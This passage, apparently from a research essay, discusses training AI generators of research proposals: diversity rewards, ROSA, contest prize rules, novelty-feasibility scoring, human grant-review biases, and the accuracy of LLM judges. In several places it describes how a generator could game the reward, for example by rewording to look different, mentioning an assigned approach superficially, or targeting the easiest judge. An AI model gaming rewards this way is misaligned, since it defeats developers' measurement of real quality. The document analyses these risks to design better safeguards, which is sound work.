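Bonuses on individual words are easier still to exploit. In *Diversity-Aware Policy Optimization for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Yao, Cheng and colleagues (2025) reward a model for uncertainty about the next token (a word or part of a word). When they applied the bonus to every answer, it mostly added variety to wrong answers, so they limited it to correct ones. Average accuracy on four maths benchmarks rose from 62.2% to 64.4%. As Li and colleagues point out, uncertainty about the next token doesn't measure differences in meaning. A generator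 could raise it by choosing freely among synonyms while describing the same lid. Limiting the bonus to good proposals would still be a sensible precaution with any of these methods.

### Can a measure ignore the wording?

A developer can use the rewriting test from the grant study to check a diversity measure before training. A model paraphrases each proposal, and the developer compares the proposal's distance from its paraphrase with its distance from a different idea about the same problem. If the first distance is often as large as the second, the measure mainly reflects style.

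The developer should repeat this test during training with fresh proposals, and have people read some of the pairs that the measure rates as most different. Qian and colleagues' measure passed when a model rewrote abstracts in the ordinary way, but nobody had trained that model to increase the distance. A generator rewarded for distance may produce wording that an ordinary paraphrase would never contain.

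Comparing less text should also help. A separate model could reduce each proposal to one sentence about its mechanism and one about the result that would prove it wrong, and the similarity measure would compare only those sentences. A stricter test is whether a single experiment would settle both proposals. If weak grip strength in many adults would rule out both the "pressure-calibrated closure" and the "grip-signature cap", they depend on the same assumption despite their different names. This test comes closest to measuring the correlation in quality that makes similarity harmful. The summarizing model can still make mistakes, though, and a generator may learn to exploit them.

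### Prizes that depend on the margin of victory

Contest theory suggests a way to encourage variety without measuring similarity. *Inducing Variety* (Letina and Schmutzler, 2019) studies contests in which quality depends on the approach a supplier chooses and nobody knows in advance which approach is best. Variety helps the buyer in these contests because it makes it more likely that at least one supplier has chosen the best approach.

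An ordinary prize may fail to keep proposals different, as a small example shows. Suppose approaches lie on a line from 0 to 100, the ideal one is equally likely to be anywhere, and an entry loses one point for each unit of distance from it. With two entrants at 25 and 75, the sponsor's best entry loses 12.5 points on average. But if the closer entry wins a fixed prize, the entrant at 25 can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 62.5% by moving to 50. The other then has a reason to move inwards too. Both end up at 50, where the best entry loses 25 points on average.

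Suppose instead that the winner receives its margin of victory. An entrant at 25 facing a rival at 75 earns 18.75 on average. Moving to 50 would reduce that to 14.06, because the entrant would win more often but by less. If both stood at 50, neither would earn anything. The two therefore stay at 25 and 75, which is also best for the sponsor.

The contest that Letina and Schmutzler find best for the buyer is a simpler version, which they call a bonus tournament. Each supplier asks for either a low price or a high one. If a supplier asks for the high price and its rival asks for the low one, it wins only if its entry is better by more than the difference in price, so a large lead earns a bonus.

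ROSA, the method in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, uses almost the same rule to train a generator. The developer specifies several reward functions that could each be right, with a probability for each. For every function, a proposal's credit is

best score in the group − best score without this proposal

Only the winning proposal can receive credit, equal to its lead over the runner-up. The developer then averages the credits, weighted by the probabilities. In the example below, two equally trusted judges disagree about four proposals.

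| Proposal | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Average score minus group mean | ROSA credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | +0.375 | 0.5 |
| B | 7 | 3 | −0.125 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 6 | −0.125 | 0.5 |
| D | 5 | 5 | −0.125 | 0 |

Training on the average score would make A more common and C rarer. ROSA rewards both, because each is the best proposal according to one of the judges.

This rule gives no credit to a proposal or its copy, and it doesn't require a measure of similarity. If B were a reworded version of A and also scored 8, removing either would leave the best score unchanged, so neither would earn credit from Judge 1. Small scoring errors weaken this protection, since a copy that happens to score 8.1 still earns a little, but the rewording itself earns nothing.

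The disagreement between judges is essential. With a single reward function and fixed scores, a generator can't do better than always writing the one best proposal, so the objective doesn't favor variety. A best-of-group reward can preserve a mixture of safe and risky ideas, but this depends on chance in the results, which has a similar effect to uncertainty about the reward.

ROSA also lets the developer predict the mixture in simple cases. Suppose two reward functions each accept a different answer, and the first function has a probability of 80% and the second 20%. With two samples per group, the best generator gives the first function's answer 80% of the time. With four, it gives that answer only 61% of the time, because the extra samples let it try the less likely answer more often with less risk of missing the more likely one.

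One of the paper's experiments also shows how the method can produce the wrong kind of variety. Four reward functions each accepted only correct maths answers within a different range of lengths. Ordinary training mostly produced answers of 400 to 1,600 characters, while ROSA produced answers in all four ranges with no loss of accuracy. The developers had specified different lengths, but a long answer and a short one may contain the same solution. If the judges of proposals differed only in the style they rewarded, training would produce one idea in several styles.

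In another experiment, eight judges each had their own answer to a maths problem, but only six, three or one of them were right, and the generator wasn't told which. ROSA handled these errors better than training on the average judgment or on more cautious combinations of the scores. It should therefore be most useful where experts disagree about which approaches will work, for example when one judge expects a mechanical solution to succeed and another a chemical one. Language models trained on much the same text may not disagree often enough to serve as such judges.

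### A separate competition for each approach

A developer can choose several approaches in advance instead of rewarding difference after the fact. The prompt assigns each sample an approach, and training compares it only with others assigned the same one. Suppose four lids score 8, 8, 7 and 7, and four latches score 6, 6, 5 and 5. If all eight are compared together, every lid is above the mean of 6.5 and every latch is below it, so training makes all the latches less likely. If lids and latches are compared separately, the better two of each have an advantage of +1 and the others −1, so the generator learns to write better latches without abandoning them for lids.

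Spreading samples across approaches can raise the expected best considerably. Suppose 100 samples have a correlation of 0.8 within an approach and none between approaches. If they all follow one approach, the expected best is 1.12 standard deviations above the mean, as before. If the developer divides them equally among five equally promising approaches, the expected best is about 1.9. Even if four of the approaches prove hopeless, spreading the samples does little harm, because the 20 in the fifth still have an expected best of 0.83.

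Rewording helps the generator less here because appearing different from other samples earns no reward. The generator can still game the reward by proposing the same lid every time and mentioning a latch when the prompt asks for one. The judge therefore has to check whether each proposal depends on its assigned approach, which it can do by considering whether the design would still work without the latch. That question is narrower than whether two arbitrary proposals are different, and probably easier to answer reliably.

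The main weakness of this method is that the generator won't propose approaches missing from the list. If the list contains only five kinds of mechanical closure, for example, the generator won't propose a container that dispenses one pill at a time and needs no closure. A developer could leave one group without an assigned approach and, whenever one of its proposals does well, add that proposal's approach to the list. Separate groups also reward the best proposal using a bad approach as much as the best one using a good approach, so the developer needs a minimum score or a rule for closing groups that keep failing.

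These methods can work together. Separate groups can preserve known approaches, while ROSA's rule divides credit within each group according to judges who disagree. A similarity bonus is probably best kept for the unassigned group, where nobody can say in advance what a new approach should look like and the generator has the most freedom to pass off an old one as new.

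## How should judges weigh novelty against feasibility?

A container that dispenses one pill at a time may be more novel than any grip-sensitive lid but harder to manufacture. To rank such proposals, a judge has to combine their novelty and feasibility scores, and the method can matter as much as the weights. Suppose proposal A scores 10 for novelty and 3 for feasibility, B scores 6 for both, and C scores 4 and 8. With equal weights, A ranks first if the judge adds the scores, but B ranks first if the judge multiplies them.

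| Rule | A (10, 3) | B (6, 6) | C (4, 8) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty plus feasibility | 13 | 12 | 12 | A |
| Novelty times feasibility | 30 | 36 | 32 | B |
| Novelty plus twice feasibility | 16 | 18 | 20 | C |
| Highest novelty among proposals with feasibility of at least 5 | Excluded | 6 | 4 | B |

With the same scores, each proposal wins under at least one of these four rules. All four are easy to defend, but they rest on different assumptions about what a proposal is worth.

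### What a generator would learn from each rule

If judges add the scores for novelty and feasibility, a point of novelty always makes up for a lost point of feasibility. A highly original idea that nobody can carry out (10 for novelty, 0 for feasibility) then ties with a moderately good one (5 for each). A generator trained on the sum would learn to raise whichever score is easier to raise. If it can gain four points of novelty by giving up three of feasibility, it will write more proposals that are original but harder to carry out.

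Multiplying novelty by feasibility treats novelty as the payoff from success and feasibility as roughly the chance of success. An impossible idea scores zero, and so does a feasible one that isn't new at all. One more point of feasibility would add 10 to A's score, while one more point of novelty would add only 3. The generator therefore gains most by improving a proposal's weaker side, and would learn to write balanced proposals like B.

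However, multiplying scores requires a scale with a meaningful zero. If a lenient judge added 7 points to every score, A would beat B by 170 to 169. If the scores were summed instead, the same leniency would never change the winner.

Double weight on feasibility suits a sponsor for whom failed projects are very expensive. But under this rule, a proposal with no novelty and perfect feasibility scores 20, the same as C and more than B. A generator could therefore earn a high reward by proposing something that people already do.

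The feasibility floor assumes that a sponsor needs a reasonable chance of carrying out the proposal and gains nothing from a higher one. A generator would learn to write the most novel proposals that just pass. Scoring errors matter most near the threshold, where a small mistake can exclude a good proposal. With a floor of 5, the rule also treats a feasibility score of 4.9 like a score of 1, so the generator gets no credit for coming close.

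If A, B and C form one group in group-relative training, the four rules give them these advantages:

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | +1.41 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| Product | −1.07 | +1.34 | −0.27 |
| Double weight on feasibility | −1.22 | 0 | +1.22 |
| Floor, with excluded proposals scoring 0 | −1.34 | +1.07 | +0.27 |

When the scores are added, A's one-point lead produces the largest advantage in the table because the formula divides by the standard deviation.

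The stated weights can also differ from the effective ones. Suppose a judge's novelty and feasibility scores are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. Novelty then accounts for 94% of the variance in an equally weighted sum. If a judge gives nearly every proposal a 7 for feasibility, feasibility has almost no effect on the ranking. The developer could rescale both criteria to the same spread, but that would also magnify any noise in the feasibility scores.

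### How many proposals will the sponsor carry out?

The best rule depends partly on what the sponsor does after the judging. Suppose a proposal's feasibility score divided by 10 is the probability that it works, and its novelty score is its value if it does. The sponsor carries out one, two or three independent proposals of the same kind and uses the most valuable success. The expected value is as follows.

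| Proposals carried out | All like A | All like B | All like C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 6.6 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

With one attempt, the product rule gives the right answer, and B is best. With two, A is slightly ahead, and with three it is clearly ahead, because the sponsor needs only one of the three to succeed. Risky ideas are attractive under a best-of-group reward for the same reason. A judge who doesn't know how many proposals the sponsor will carry out can't know how much a low feasibility score should count.

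The example favors novelty by using it as a measure of value, but a new idea may work perfectly and still be useless. A sponsor who wants to use this calculation should instead ask the judge how valuable a success would be.

### How grant reviewers treat novel proposals

Human judges may discount novelty even when the rule doesn't mention it. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) studied this in a grant competition at an American medical school, which drew 150 short proposals for research on diseases of the hormone system. The researchers randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 medical scientists at the university, which produced 2,130 evaluations. Evaluators and applicants didn't know each other's identities, and the evaluators worked alone. They rated only each proposal's likely impact, on a scale from 1 to 10.

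To measure novelty, a librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords, and the researchers calculated what share of each proposal's keyword pairs had never appeared together in the published literature. After they adjusted for other features of the proposals and their authors, the most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel, a large gap that slightly exceeds the standard deviation of all the scores. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of this gap. Among the least novel proposals, a little more novelty raised scores.

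The random assignment doesn't prove that novelty caused the low scores, because the researchers couldn't assign novelty itself at random. The estimate also comes from only the 689 evaluations of proposals from within the university, for which the researchers had enough information about the applicants.

Random assignment does support the study's other main result, that evaluators were harsher on proposals close to their own field. The gap between the closest and most distant evaluators was about one point. Boudreau and colleagues think this is because experts notice more flaws. A sponsor who sends one proposal to specialists and another to outsiders may therefore mistake a difference between judges for a difference in proposal quality.

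Panels at an engineering consultancy also preferred moderate novelty. *Evaluating Novelty* (Criscuolo, Dahlander and colleagues, 2017) analysed 556 applications from employees for internal research money. The panels funded 43% in full, rejected 22% and partly funded the rest. Novelty was again the share of keyword pairs that were new, but here a pair counted as new if it didn't appear in the firm's directory of expertise. A study of whether the colour of lamps affects productivity, for example, would count as highly novel.

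Applications in which about a quarter of the keyword pairs were new received the largest share of the money they requested. Applications with fewer or more new pairs received a smaller share, and 39% of all applications had more. Employees who wanted funding therefore had a reason to propose projects that were only moderately original.

Both studies measure novelty by how unusual a proposal's combination of keywords is, but an unusual combination may mean that the proposal is incoherent rather than original. Judges are right to mark down incoherent proposals.

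### Uncertainty and bad news

Judges may avoid unusual ideas because uncertainty is unpleasant. Mueller, Melwani and Goncalo (2010), in *The Bias Against Creativity*, tested this in two small experiments. In the first, they made some of the 73 participants feel uncertain by telling them they might win extra money in a random lottery. Everyone then sorted words by pressing one of two keys. Words such as "novel" shared a key with pleasant words in one round and with unpleasant words in another. People who are faster when "novel" shares a key with unpleasant words presumably associate novelty with something bad.

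People in the uncertain group had more negative associations with creativity than with practicality, while the other group showed the opposite pattern. When asked directly, both groups rated creativity positively, and their ratings did not differ significantly. A survey of judges might therefore fail to detect the bias.

The second experiment more closely resembles judging. Half of 140 students wrote an essay arguing that every problem has only one correct solution, and the other half argued that there is more than one. All the students then rated an idea for a running shoe that adjusts the thickness of its fabric to cool the foot and prevent blisters. The first group gave it 5.06 out of 7 for creativity, and the second gave it 5.76. Negative associations seem to explain only a small part of this gap, since the estimated effect of the essay fell from 0.64 to 0.56 when the researchers took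 them into account.

These students rated one idea and had no money to award, so the experiment is weak evidence of how experts choose projects. But Mueller and colleagues suspect that asking judges to find the single best entry, as contests often do, may provoke the same reaction. A sponsor could test this by asking half the judges for the best proposal and the other half for every proposal worth trying. A developer could run the same test with two versions of a judge model's prompt.

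Discussion between judges can make them more cautious. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in two real grant competitions with 369 evaluators and 97 projects. The researchers randomly showed evaluators scores from others that were higher or lower than their own. Evaluators lowered their scores more after seeing lower ones than they raised them after seeing higher ones.

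This asymmetry hurts proposals that divide opinion. Suppose three judges give one proposal 6, 6 and 6, and another 9, 6 and 3, so both average 6. Each judge then sees the average of the other two scores and moves their own score halfway towards it if it is lower than theirs, but only a quarter of the way if it is higher. The first proposal stays at 6, while the second drops to about 5.6. Recording the scores before any discussion would at least show the sponsor how much the discussion changed them. The same precaution makes sense for judge models that deliberate, as in *Debate as Reward*.

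### Peers and managers want different ideas

The choice of judge can change the proposals as well as the scores, because people try to write what they think the judge will like. Bol, LaViers and Sandvik (2023), in *Creativity Contests*, tested this with workers on an online labor market, who often fill in surveys. The workers suggested questions that would catch survey-takers who weren't paying attention. Some knew that other workers would judge their ideas, while others expected to be judged by people who run surveys, in effect their managers.

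*Creativity Contests* found that workers judged by their peers submitted more ideas, and more creative ones, than workers judged by managers, although no more people took part. The best ideas written for peers were more novel, while ideas written for managers were more useful on average. This would make sense if workers thought that managers, who have to put the ideas into practice, would care more about feasibility and cost.

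The judges' scores support that explanation. *The Creativity Contest*, an earlier working paper on the experiment, found that managers gave usefulness 2.7 to 4.2 times as much weight as peers did when rating an idea's overall creativity. All the judges were told that a creative idea is both useful and novel, yet the overall ratings had a correlation of 0.96 with novelty and only 0.43 with usefulness. A sponsor who asks for a single overall score therefore lets the judges choose the weights. Sponsors can avoid this by asking for separate scores and combining them with a published formula.

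Peer judges' effect on creativity is less certain than their effect on the number of ideas. The working paper reports no difference in average novelty, and lower average creativity with peer judges in some analyses. In both versions, managers drew more useful ideas.

The experiment also compared one prize of $100 with ten prizes of $10. Ten prizes didn't increase participation overall, but they did bring in more ideas from older workers and from those who weren't men. They also made the ideas less creative, and workers spent less time on each one and wrote shorter texts. In the working paper, average novelty and creativity were about 8% lower with ten prizes. A single prize also produced more novel entries in the Mexican software contest, so this result has some support from two quite different settings.

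A generator can't use a judge's job title to predict the judge's tastes unless the prompt includes the title. Even without the title, training on managers' scores should make its proposals more useful, because the reward gives usefulness more weight. A developer could train one generator on scores from engineers who would have to build the designs and another on scores from designers who wouldn't, then have both groups judge the results.

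### Can language models recognize novelty?

A formula is only as good as the scores that go into it, and AI judges seem to be poor at scoring novelty. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, tested them on research questions. These are simpler to judge than full proposals because they don't include a method. The test had four steps:

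1. Language models read 746 recent, relatively well-cited computer science papers. For each one, they identified the earlier work it built on, the gaps its authors saw there and the questions it set out to answer. This gave 1,434 questions that real researchers had pursued.
2. Six generators read the earlier work behind each question and wrote five questions of their own.
3. Two judge models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored the questions from 0 to 3 for originality, non-obviousness and how well they addressed a gap. They scored each question alone and then alongside the others.
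4. For 50 cases, two human experts compared the authors' question with the best of GPT-5.5's five, without knowing which was which. They judged only which was less obvious.

The experts and the AI judges mostly disagreed.

| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
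| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The two experts made the same choice in 60% of cases and the two AI judges in 52%, but an expert and an AI judge agreed in only 22% to 40%. Adding a second AI judge would therefore have done little to correct the first.

Direct comparison made the AI judges favor the generated questions more strongly. Across the whole benchmark, both judges rated GPT-5.5's best question less obvious than the authors' in 27% of cases when they scored each question alone, and in 49% when they saw the questions together. Comparisons are useful for breaking ties, but here they mostly broke them in favor of questions the experts liked less.

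The experts complained that many generated questions were narrow and stayed too close to the earlier papers. These questions sounded like research gaps but didn't open up much to investigate. When Sinhahajari and colleagues asked the AI judges specifically whether a question was tied to its sources, the judges found the authors' question less tied to them in 82% and 90% of the 50 cases. These answers matched the first expert's choices about three-quarters of the time, but the second expert's only about half the time. Asking the AI judges something more specific helped, but it didn't make them reliable judges of novelty.

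Training could make the problem worse. When the researchers changed Gemini's prompt so that it wrote broader questions, its average originality score from the Gemini judge fell from 2.39 to 1.90, so rewarding a generator with this judge's scores could push it back toward narrow questions. Measuring distance from earlier papers would not have helped either, because the generated questions were slightly farther from those papers than the authors' questions were.

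The test is somewhat hard on the AI judges. They scored five generated questions against one from a published paper, so the generator had five chances to get a lucky score. The papers had above-average citations, and the models that reconstructed their questions had read the finished papers. Fifty cases and two experts are also too few for precise estimates, and newer models may judge better. Still, these limitations are unlikely to explain why Gemini preferred the generated question ten times as often as the paper's when both experts leaned the other way.

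The benchmark doesn't test whether a judge can recognize an idea that someone has already published. A judge that knew the authors' paper might even have given its question a lower score for being familiar. A developer can test recognition by rewording published ideas, mixing them with new proposals and counting how many of the reworded ideas the judge calls novel. Repeating the test with and without a literature search would show whether the judge lacks the knowledge or fails to use it.

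A better formula can't correct a mistaken novelty score. Suppose C is a narrow extension of known work, and an AI judge gives it 8 for novelty instead of 4. C then wins under all four rules. It wins by 16 to 13 under the sum, 64 to 36 under the product, and 24 to 18 with double weight on feasibility, and it has the highest novelty score of the proposals above the feasibility floor. Narrow extensions are usually feasible, so a judge that mistakes them for novel ideas gives the generator an easy way to score well on both criteria. Experts should check a sample of the novelty scores before a developer raises the weight on novelty.

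### Rules that protect unusual proposals

Averaging scores from more judges doesn't help if they all discount novelty. If each judge takes two points off an unusual proposal, the average is two points lower. A sponsor who wants more unusual projects has to change how it turns scores into decisions, or the conditions under which judges work.

One option is to let each judge fund a proposal that the others would reject. Data from Boudreau and colleagues don't support the usual argument for this, which is that unusual proposals divide opinion, so averaging the scores hides their supporters. Evaluators in their study disagreed no more about the most novel proposals than about the rest.

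Letting any one judge fund a proposal can still help unusual ones. Suppose five judges score independently, giving conventional proposals an average of 6 and unusual ones an average of 4, with a standard deviation of 2 for both. If a score of at least 8 from any judge is enough for funding, about 58% of conventional proposals and 11% of unusual ones would be funded. If the sponsor instead used the average score, with a threshold that funded the same 58% of conventional proposals, only 2% of unusual ones would pass. The single-judge rule therefore makes an unusual proposal about five times as likely to be funded, though still much less likely than a conventional one.

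This calculation ignores the budget, and in practice each judge could use the power only once or twice. The rule also makes mistakes more likely, because a bad proposal has to impress only one judge. The equivalent in training is to reward a proposal for its highest score from any judge, which can teach a generator to write for whichever judge is easiest to impress. ROSA's rule is safer in this respect because a proposal also has to beat the rest of its group.

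Separate tracks guarantee that some unusual proposals get funded. If a sponsor has two grants, one could go to the proposal with the highest score when feasibility counts double, and the other to the most novel proposal with a feasibility score of at least 3. C would win the first grant and A the second. The sponsor decides in advance how much risk to take, and the judges of the second grant compare bold ideas only with each other. In training, the two tracks would be separate groups, like the groups for different approaches.

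Funders are discussing a similar protection. *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) describes a proposal by Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon to judge researchers and their past work more than the text of an application, with safeguards that include reserved funding. This is still a suggestion, so it provides no evidence on whether reserving money leads to better projects. Reserving money for unusual work gives applicants a reason to make ordinary work sound unusual, and the AI judges in the research-question test might well have mistaken it for unusual work.

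The best evidence concerns how panels work. Criscuolo and colleagues found that panels with more to read gave novel projects less support. A typical meeting covered 44 proposals, and one covered 118. In the panel whose order of discussion the researchers knew, novel projects also did worse when discussed later in the meeting. Panels whose members had more varied expertise supported more novelty. Having a panel member in the applicant's office didn't help the most novel projects, contrary to the researchers' expectations.

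These patterns come from one firm, not from an experiment, but shorter meetings and a random order of discussion are easy to try. A developer can also check whether a judge model gives the same proposal a lower score late in a long batch than early in a short one. If it does, smaller batches would be a simple fix.

### Are judges right to discount novelty?

Perhaps judges give novel proposals low scores because most novel proposals fail. Boudreau and colleagues couldn't rule out that novel projects have worse expected results, and Criscuolo and colleagues had no data on how the funded projects turned out. If a typical unusual proposal resembles A, with a 30% chance of success, a judge who prefers B for a single attempt is right, and removing the discount would waste money. Scores given to written proposals can't show whether novel ideas work when someone carries them out.

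Boudreau and colleagues found that scores for novel projects varied no more than scores for other projects. If novel projects vary more in true quality, with some excellent and others terrible, this suggests that the evaluators couldn't tell which were which. It doesn't show that the average score was too low, because judges who can't tell which novel proposals will succeed may be right to give them all a similar, low score.

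If judges score only expected impact, the sponsor can't distinguish a proposal with a small chance of a great success from one with a good chance of a modest success. Judges could instead estimate both the chance that a proposal works and its value if it does. The sponsor would then combine the two numbers according to how many proposals it can carry out.

Trattner and LaRosa object to the discount for a different reason. They argue that feasibility often depends on who received money before. They compare two projects on AI systems that deliver news. One is for a language with few speakers and has no dataset, no agreed measure of success and no partner organization. The other is for a widely used English-language system, and its researchers already have data and early results. A panel could reasonably call the second more feasible, but if panels always choose on that basis, the first language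 will remain poorly studied because nobody studied it before.

A 2018 study of Dutch research funding by Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt compared early-career researchers who narrowly won a grant with others who narrowly missed one. The two groups had nearly identical review scores, but the winners received more than twice as much further funding over the next eight years. The gap arose partly because the losers applied less often, and the study didn't find that the winners' research achievements explained it. A track record can therefore reflect early luck as well as ability.

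A generator trained to score well on feasibility would probably learn to prefer topics with public datasets and standard tests, since a judge can easily see that such projects are possible. To reduce this effect, a judge could ask separately whether a proposal conflicts with known facts and what preparation it would need. A missing dataset would then count against a proposal without ruling it out, while a conflict with the laws of physics would still rule it out.

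Trattner and LaRosa suggest small grants for preparatory work, which funders would award for the uncertainty that work resolves. Suppose A pays 100 if it works and B pays 60, with the same 30% and 60% chances as before, and each costs 25 to carry out. Without preparation, the expected profit is 5 for A and 11 for B. Now suppose the sponsor can learn whether a project will work by first running a pilot that costs 3, and then pays the 25 only for a success. The expected profit rises to 19.5 for A and 18 for B. The pilot helps A more because A is more likely to fail, so the pilot more often saves the cost of the full project.

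## How well can judges pick the best of many proposals?

An AI system can write 1,000 proposals overnight, but few sponsors can pilot that many, even if each pilot is inexpensive. Most proposals will be scored but not piloted, so the value of the pool depends on how closely the scores match the proposals' quality.

Suppose true quality and the judge's scores both follow normal distributions, each measured in standard deviations from its average. Let r be the correlation between them, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one who guesses. A proposal with a score of s then has an expected quality of r · s. Among N independent proposals, the top score averages m(N), the expected maximum of N normal draws, so

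expected quality of the pick = r · m(N)

| Proposals | r = 0.26 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 0.65 | 1.25 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.84 | 1.62 | 3.24 |

A correlation of 0.26 is realistic for a language model scoring grant applications. With such a judge, going from 100 proposals to 1,000 improves the pick by 0.19 standard deviations. Staying with 100 proposals but raising the correlation to 0.5 improves it by 0.60. The developer would need roughly 800,000 proposals to get that larger improvement without a better judge.

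The correlation r also determines how often the judge prefers the better of two random proposals. The share is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, which is 58% at r = 0.26 and 67% at r = 0.5. A judge who does only slightly better than a coin toss on pairs can therefore still be useful for picking from a large pool.

A judge's errors matter more when the proposals are similar. If the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with quality, the variance of the errors is three times the variance of quality. If the proposals' qualities then have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, the variance of quality within the pool falls to a fifth, but the errors stay the same size. The correlation between scores and quality within the pool drops to 0.25. The judge's pick from 100 proposals is then expected to be only 0.28 standard deviations above average, instead of 1.25, where the standard deviation is that of quality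 among unrelated proposals.

### Why the winner's score is too high

The proposal with the top score is usually better than average, but its score usually overstates its quality. Suppose each score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both have a standard deviation of 1 point. The winner among 100 proposals then scores about 3.5 points above average, but half of that lead is error. If the correlation between score and true quality is 0.26, error accounts for 93% of the lead. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value.

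The top-scoring proposal is still the best choice if all the scores are equally reliable, but the curse can change the best choice when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose the average proposal scores 6, quality has a standard deviation of 1, and each reviewer's error has a variance of 3. A proposal that one reviewer scores 9 has an expected quality of 6.75, because three-quarters of its lead over the average is probably error. A proposal that averages 8 across three reviewers has an expected quality of 7, so it is the better choice.

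A sponsor who compares the winner with an existing project, or with the winner of a smaller pool, should also correct for the curse. A new score from an independent judge avoids the problem because the sponsor didn't use it to choose the winner.

### Testing judges against reviews, citations and experts

Xin and colleagues tested 23 existing judges of research ideas and two versions of their own reward model, IdeaReward. A language model first turned each paper into a short anonymous description with a title, research question, motivation, method and experiment plan. The judges then had to identify the best idea in each of 3,056 comparisons, most between two ideas and 549 among four.

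| Evidence of quality | Comparisons | How the researchers chose the better idea in a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 1,865 | A conference accepted one paper and rejected another from the same area, with average review scores at least 0.5 apart |
| Citations | 1,091 | One paper had at least 30 citations, and at least twice as many per day as a very similar paper from the same three months |
| Experts | 100 | Two experts chose between a human idea and an AI idea, or between two AI ideas |

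The table below gives the share of pairs in which each judge was right, where guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | Reviews | Citations | Human idea against AI idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of eight general reward models in each column | 51.9% | 50.8% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 79% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 62.8% | 57.6% | 81% |
| Tong and colleagues' citation judge | 51.6% | 60.6% | 20% |
| IdeaReward (Qwen version) | 67.8% | 72.4% | 98% |

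The best existing judges reached 62.8% on reviews and 60.6% on citations. IdeaReward, with only 8 billion parameters, did better because Xin and colleagues trained it on 19,670 pairs of ideas, many of them from earlier reviews and citation counts. Training on one kind of evidence didn't carry over to the other, since the judge trained on citations scored close to chance on reviews.

These figures probably overstate how well every judge would do in practice, because Xin and colleagues left out close calls, and a developer choosing among the top few proposals faces almost only close calls. IdeaReward picked the best of four ideas about 41% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Most of the existing judges could separate very weak ideas from ordinary rejected ones but struggled to tell good ideas apart, so they may be better at removing the worst proposals than at choosing the best.

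In the test with seven candidate ideas per topic, experts preferred IdeaReward's choice to a general reward model's 82% of the time and to GPT-5.5's 63% of the time, excluding ties. The result against GPT-5.5 could be due to chance.

### Why general reward models preferred the AI ideas

The eight general reward models agreed with the experts on only 8% to 41% of the pairs that matched a human idea with an AI one. Guessing would have done better, so the models must have given high scores for something the experts did not value. Developers train these models to recognize good chatbot answers, which depends on qualities such as helpfulness and style. Language models learn to write from similar rewards, so their research ideas probably have the polish that reward models score highly. When both ideas came from AI, this advantage largely cancelled out, and agreement with the experts rose to between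 43% and 78%.

When a pool contains both AI and human ideas, a judge like this does worse than picking at random. Its scores correlate negatively with quality, so the expected quality of its pick falls as the pool grows. With more candidates, a polished AI idea is more likely to beat a better human one.

IdeaReward's 98% comes from only 50 pairs. Its training data included pairs of human and AI ideas, so it may have partly learned to recognize AI writing, which wouldn't help a developer whose proposals all come from one generator. Its 94% on pairs of AI ideas is more relevant, though that also comes from 50 pairs.

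### What reviews and citations miss

Reviewers read finished papers, so their scores reflect the results and the writing as well as the idea. An ordinary idea that worked can score higher than a better one that was tested badly. Xin and colleagues checked 200 comparisons by asking people to judge the ideas alone, and their first choice matched the papers' outcomes 84.5% of the time, so a judge with perfect taste in ideas would score only about 85% when measured against those outcomes.

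Citations measure attention, which a paper can also get from a fashionable topic or from offering a convenient baseline for other methods. The papers in this test were at most a year and a half old, which puts ideas that catch on slowly at a disadvantage.

Both kinds of evidence also exclude ideas that nobody carried out and experiments that nobody wrote up. Many proposals in a generator's raw output would have ended that way, so a judge's accuracy on published work may not hold for them. Judges are also weak at assessing novelty. Xin and colleagues gave four systems ideas that had already been published, and each system rated at least 42% of them as novel.

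Measured results are another source of training data. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, a small model learned to predict which of two methods would score higher on a public benchmark. It was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. Reviewers' tastes and popularity don't directly affect these outcomes, but all the methods had again been published, and pairs with nearly equal results were left out.

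### Scoring grant applications

Grant applications are a more realistic test, because the proposed work hasn't been done yet and the weak applications are still in the pool. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) had six language models score 2,267 applications to two UK research councils, one for the social sciences and one for engineering and the physical sciences. The models read only the vision and approach sections of each application.

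The best model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, scored each application ten times using differently worded prompts, and the researchers averaged the scores. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which compares the order of the applications rather than their scores.

| Scores compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model and the average of the reviewers | 0.26 |
| The model and one reviewer | 0.19 |
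| Two reviewers | 0.24 |
| The model and one panel member | 0.14 |
| Two panel members | 0.38 |

The model agreed with a single reviewer slightly less (0.19) than reviewers agreed with each other (0.24), which makes it slightly worse than one more reviewer. Its agreement with the average of several reviewers was higher (0.26), but that doesn't show that it beat the reviewers, because an average is less noisy than a single score and so easier to agree with. Panel members agreed with each other more than reviewers did, partly because they had already read the reviewers' scores and comments.

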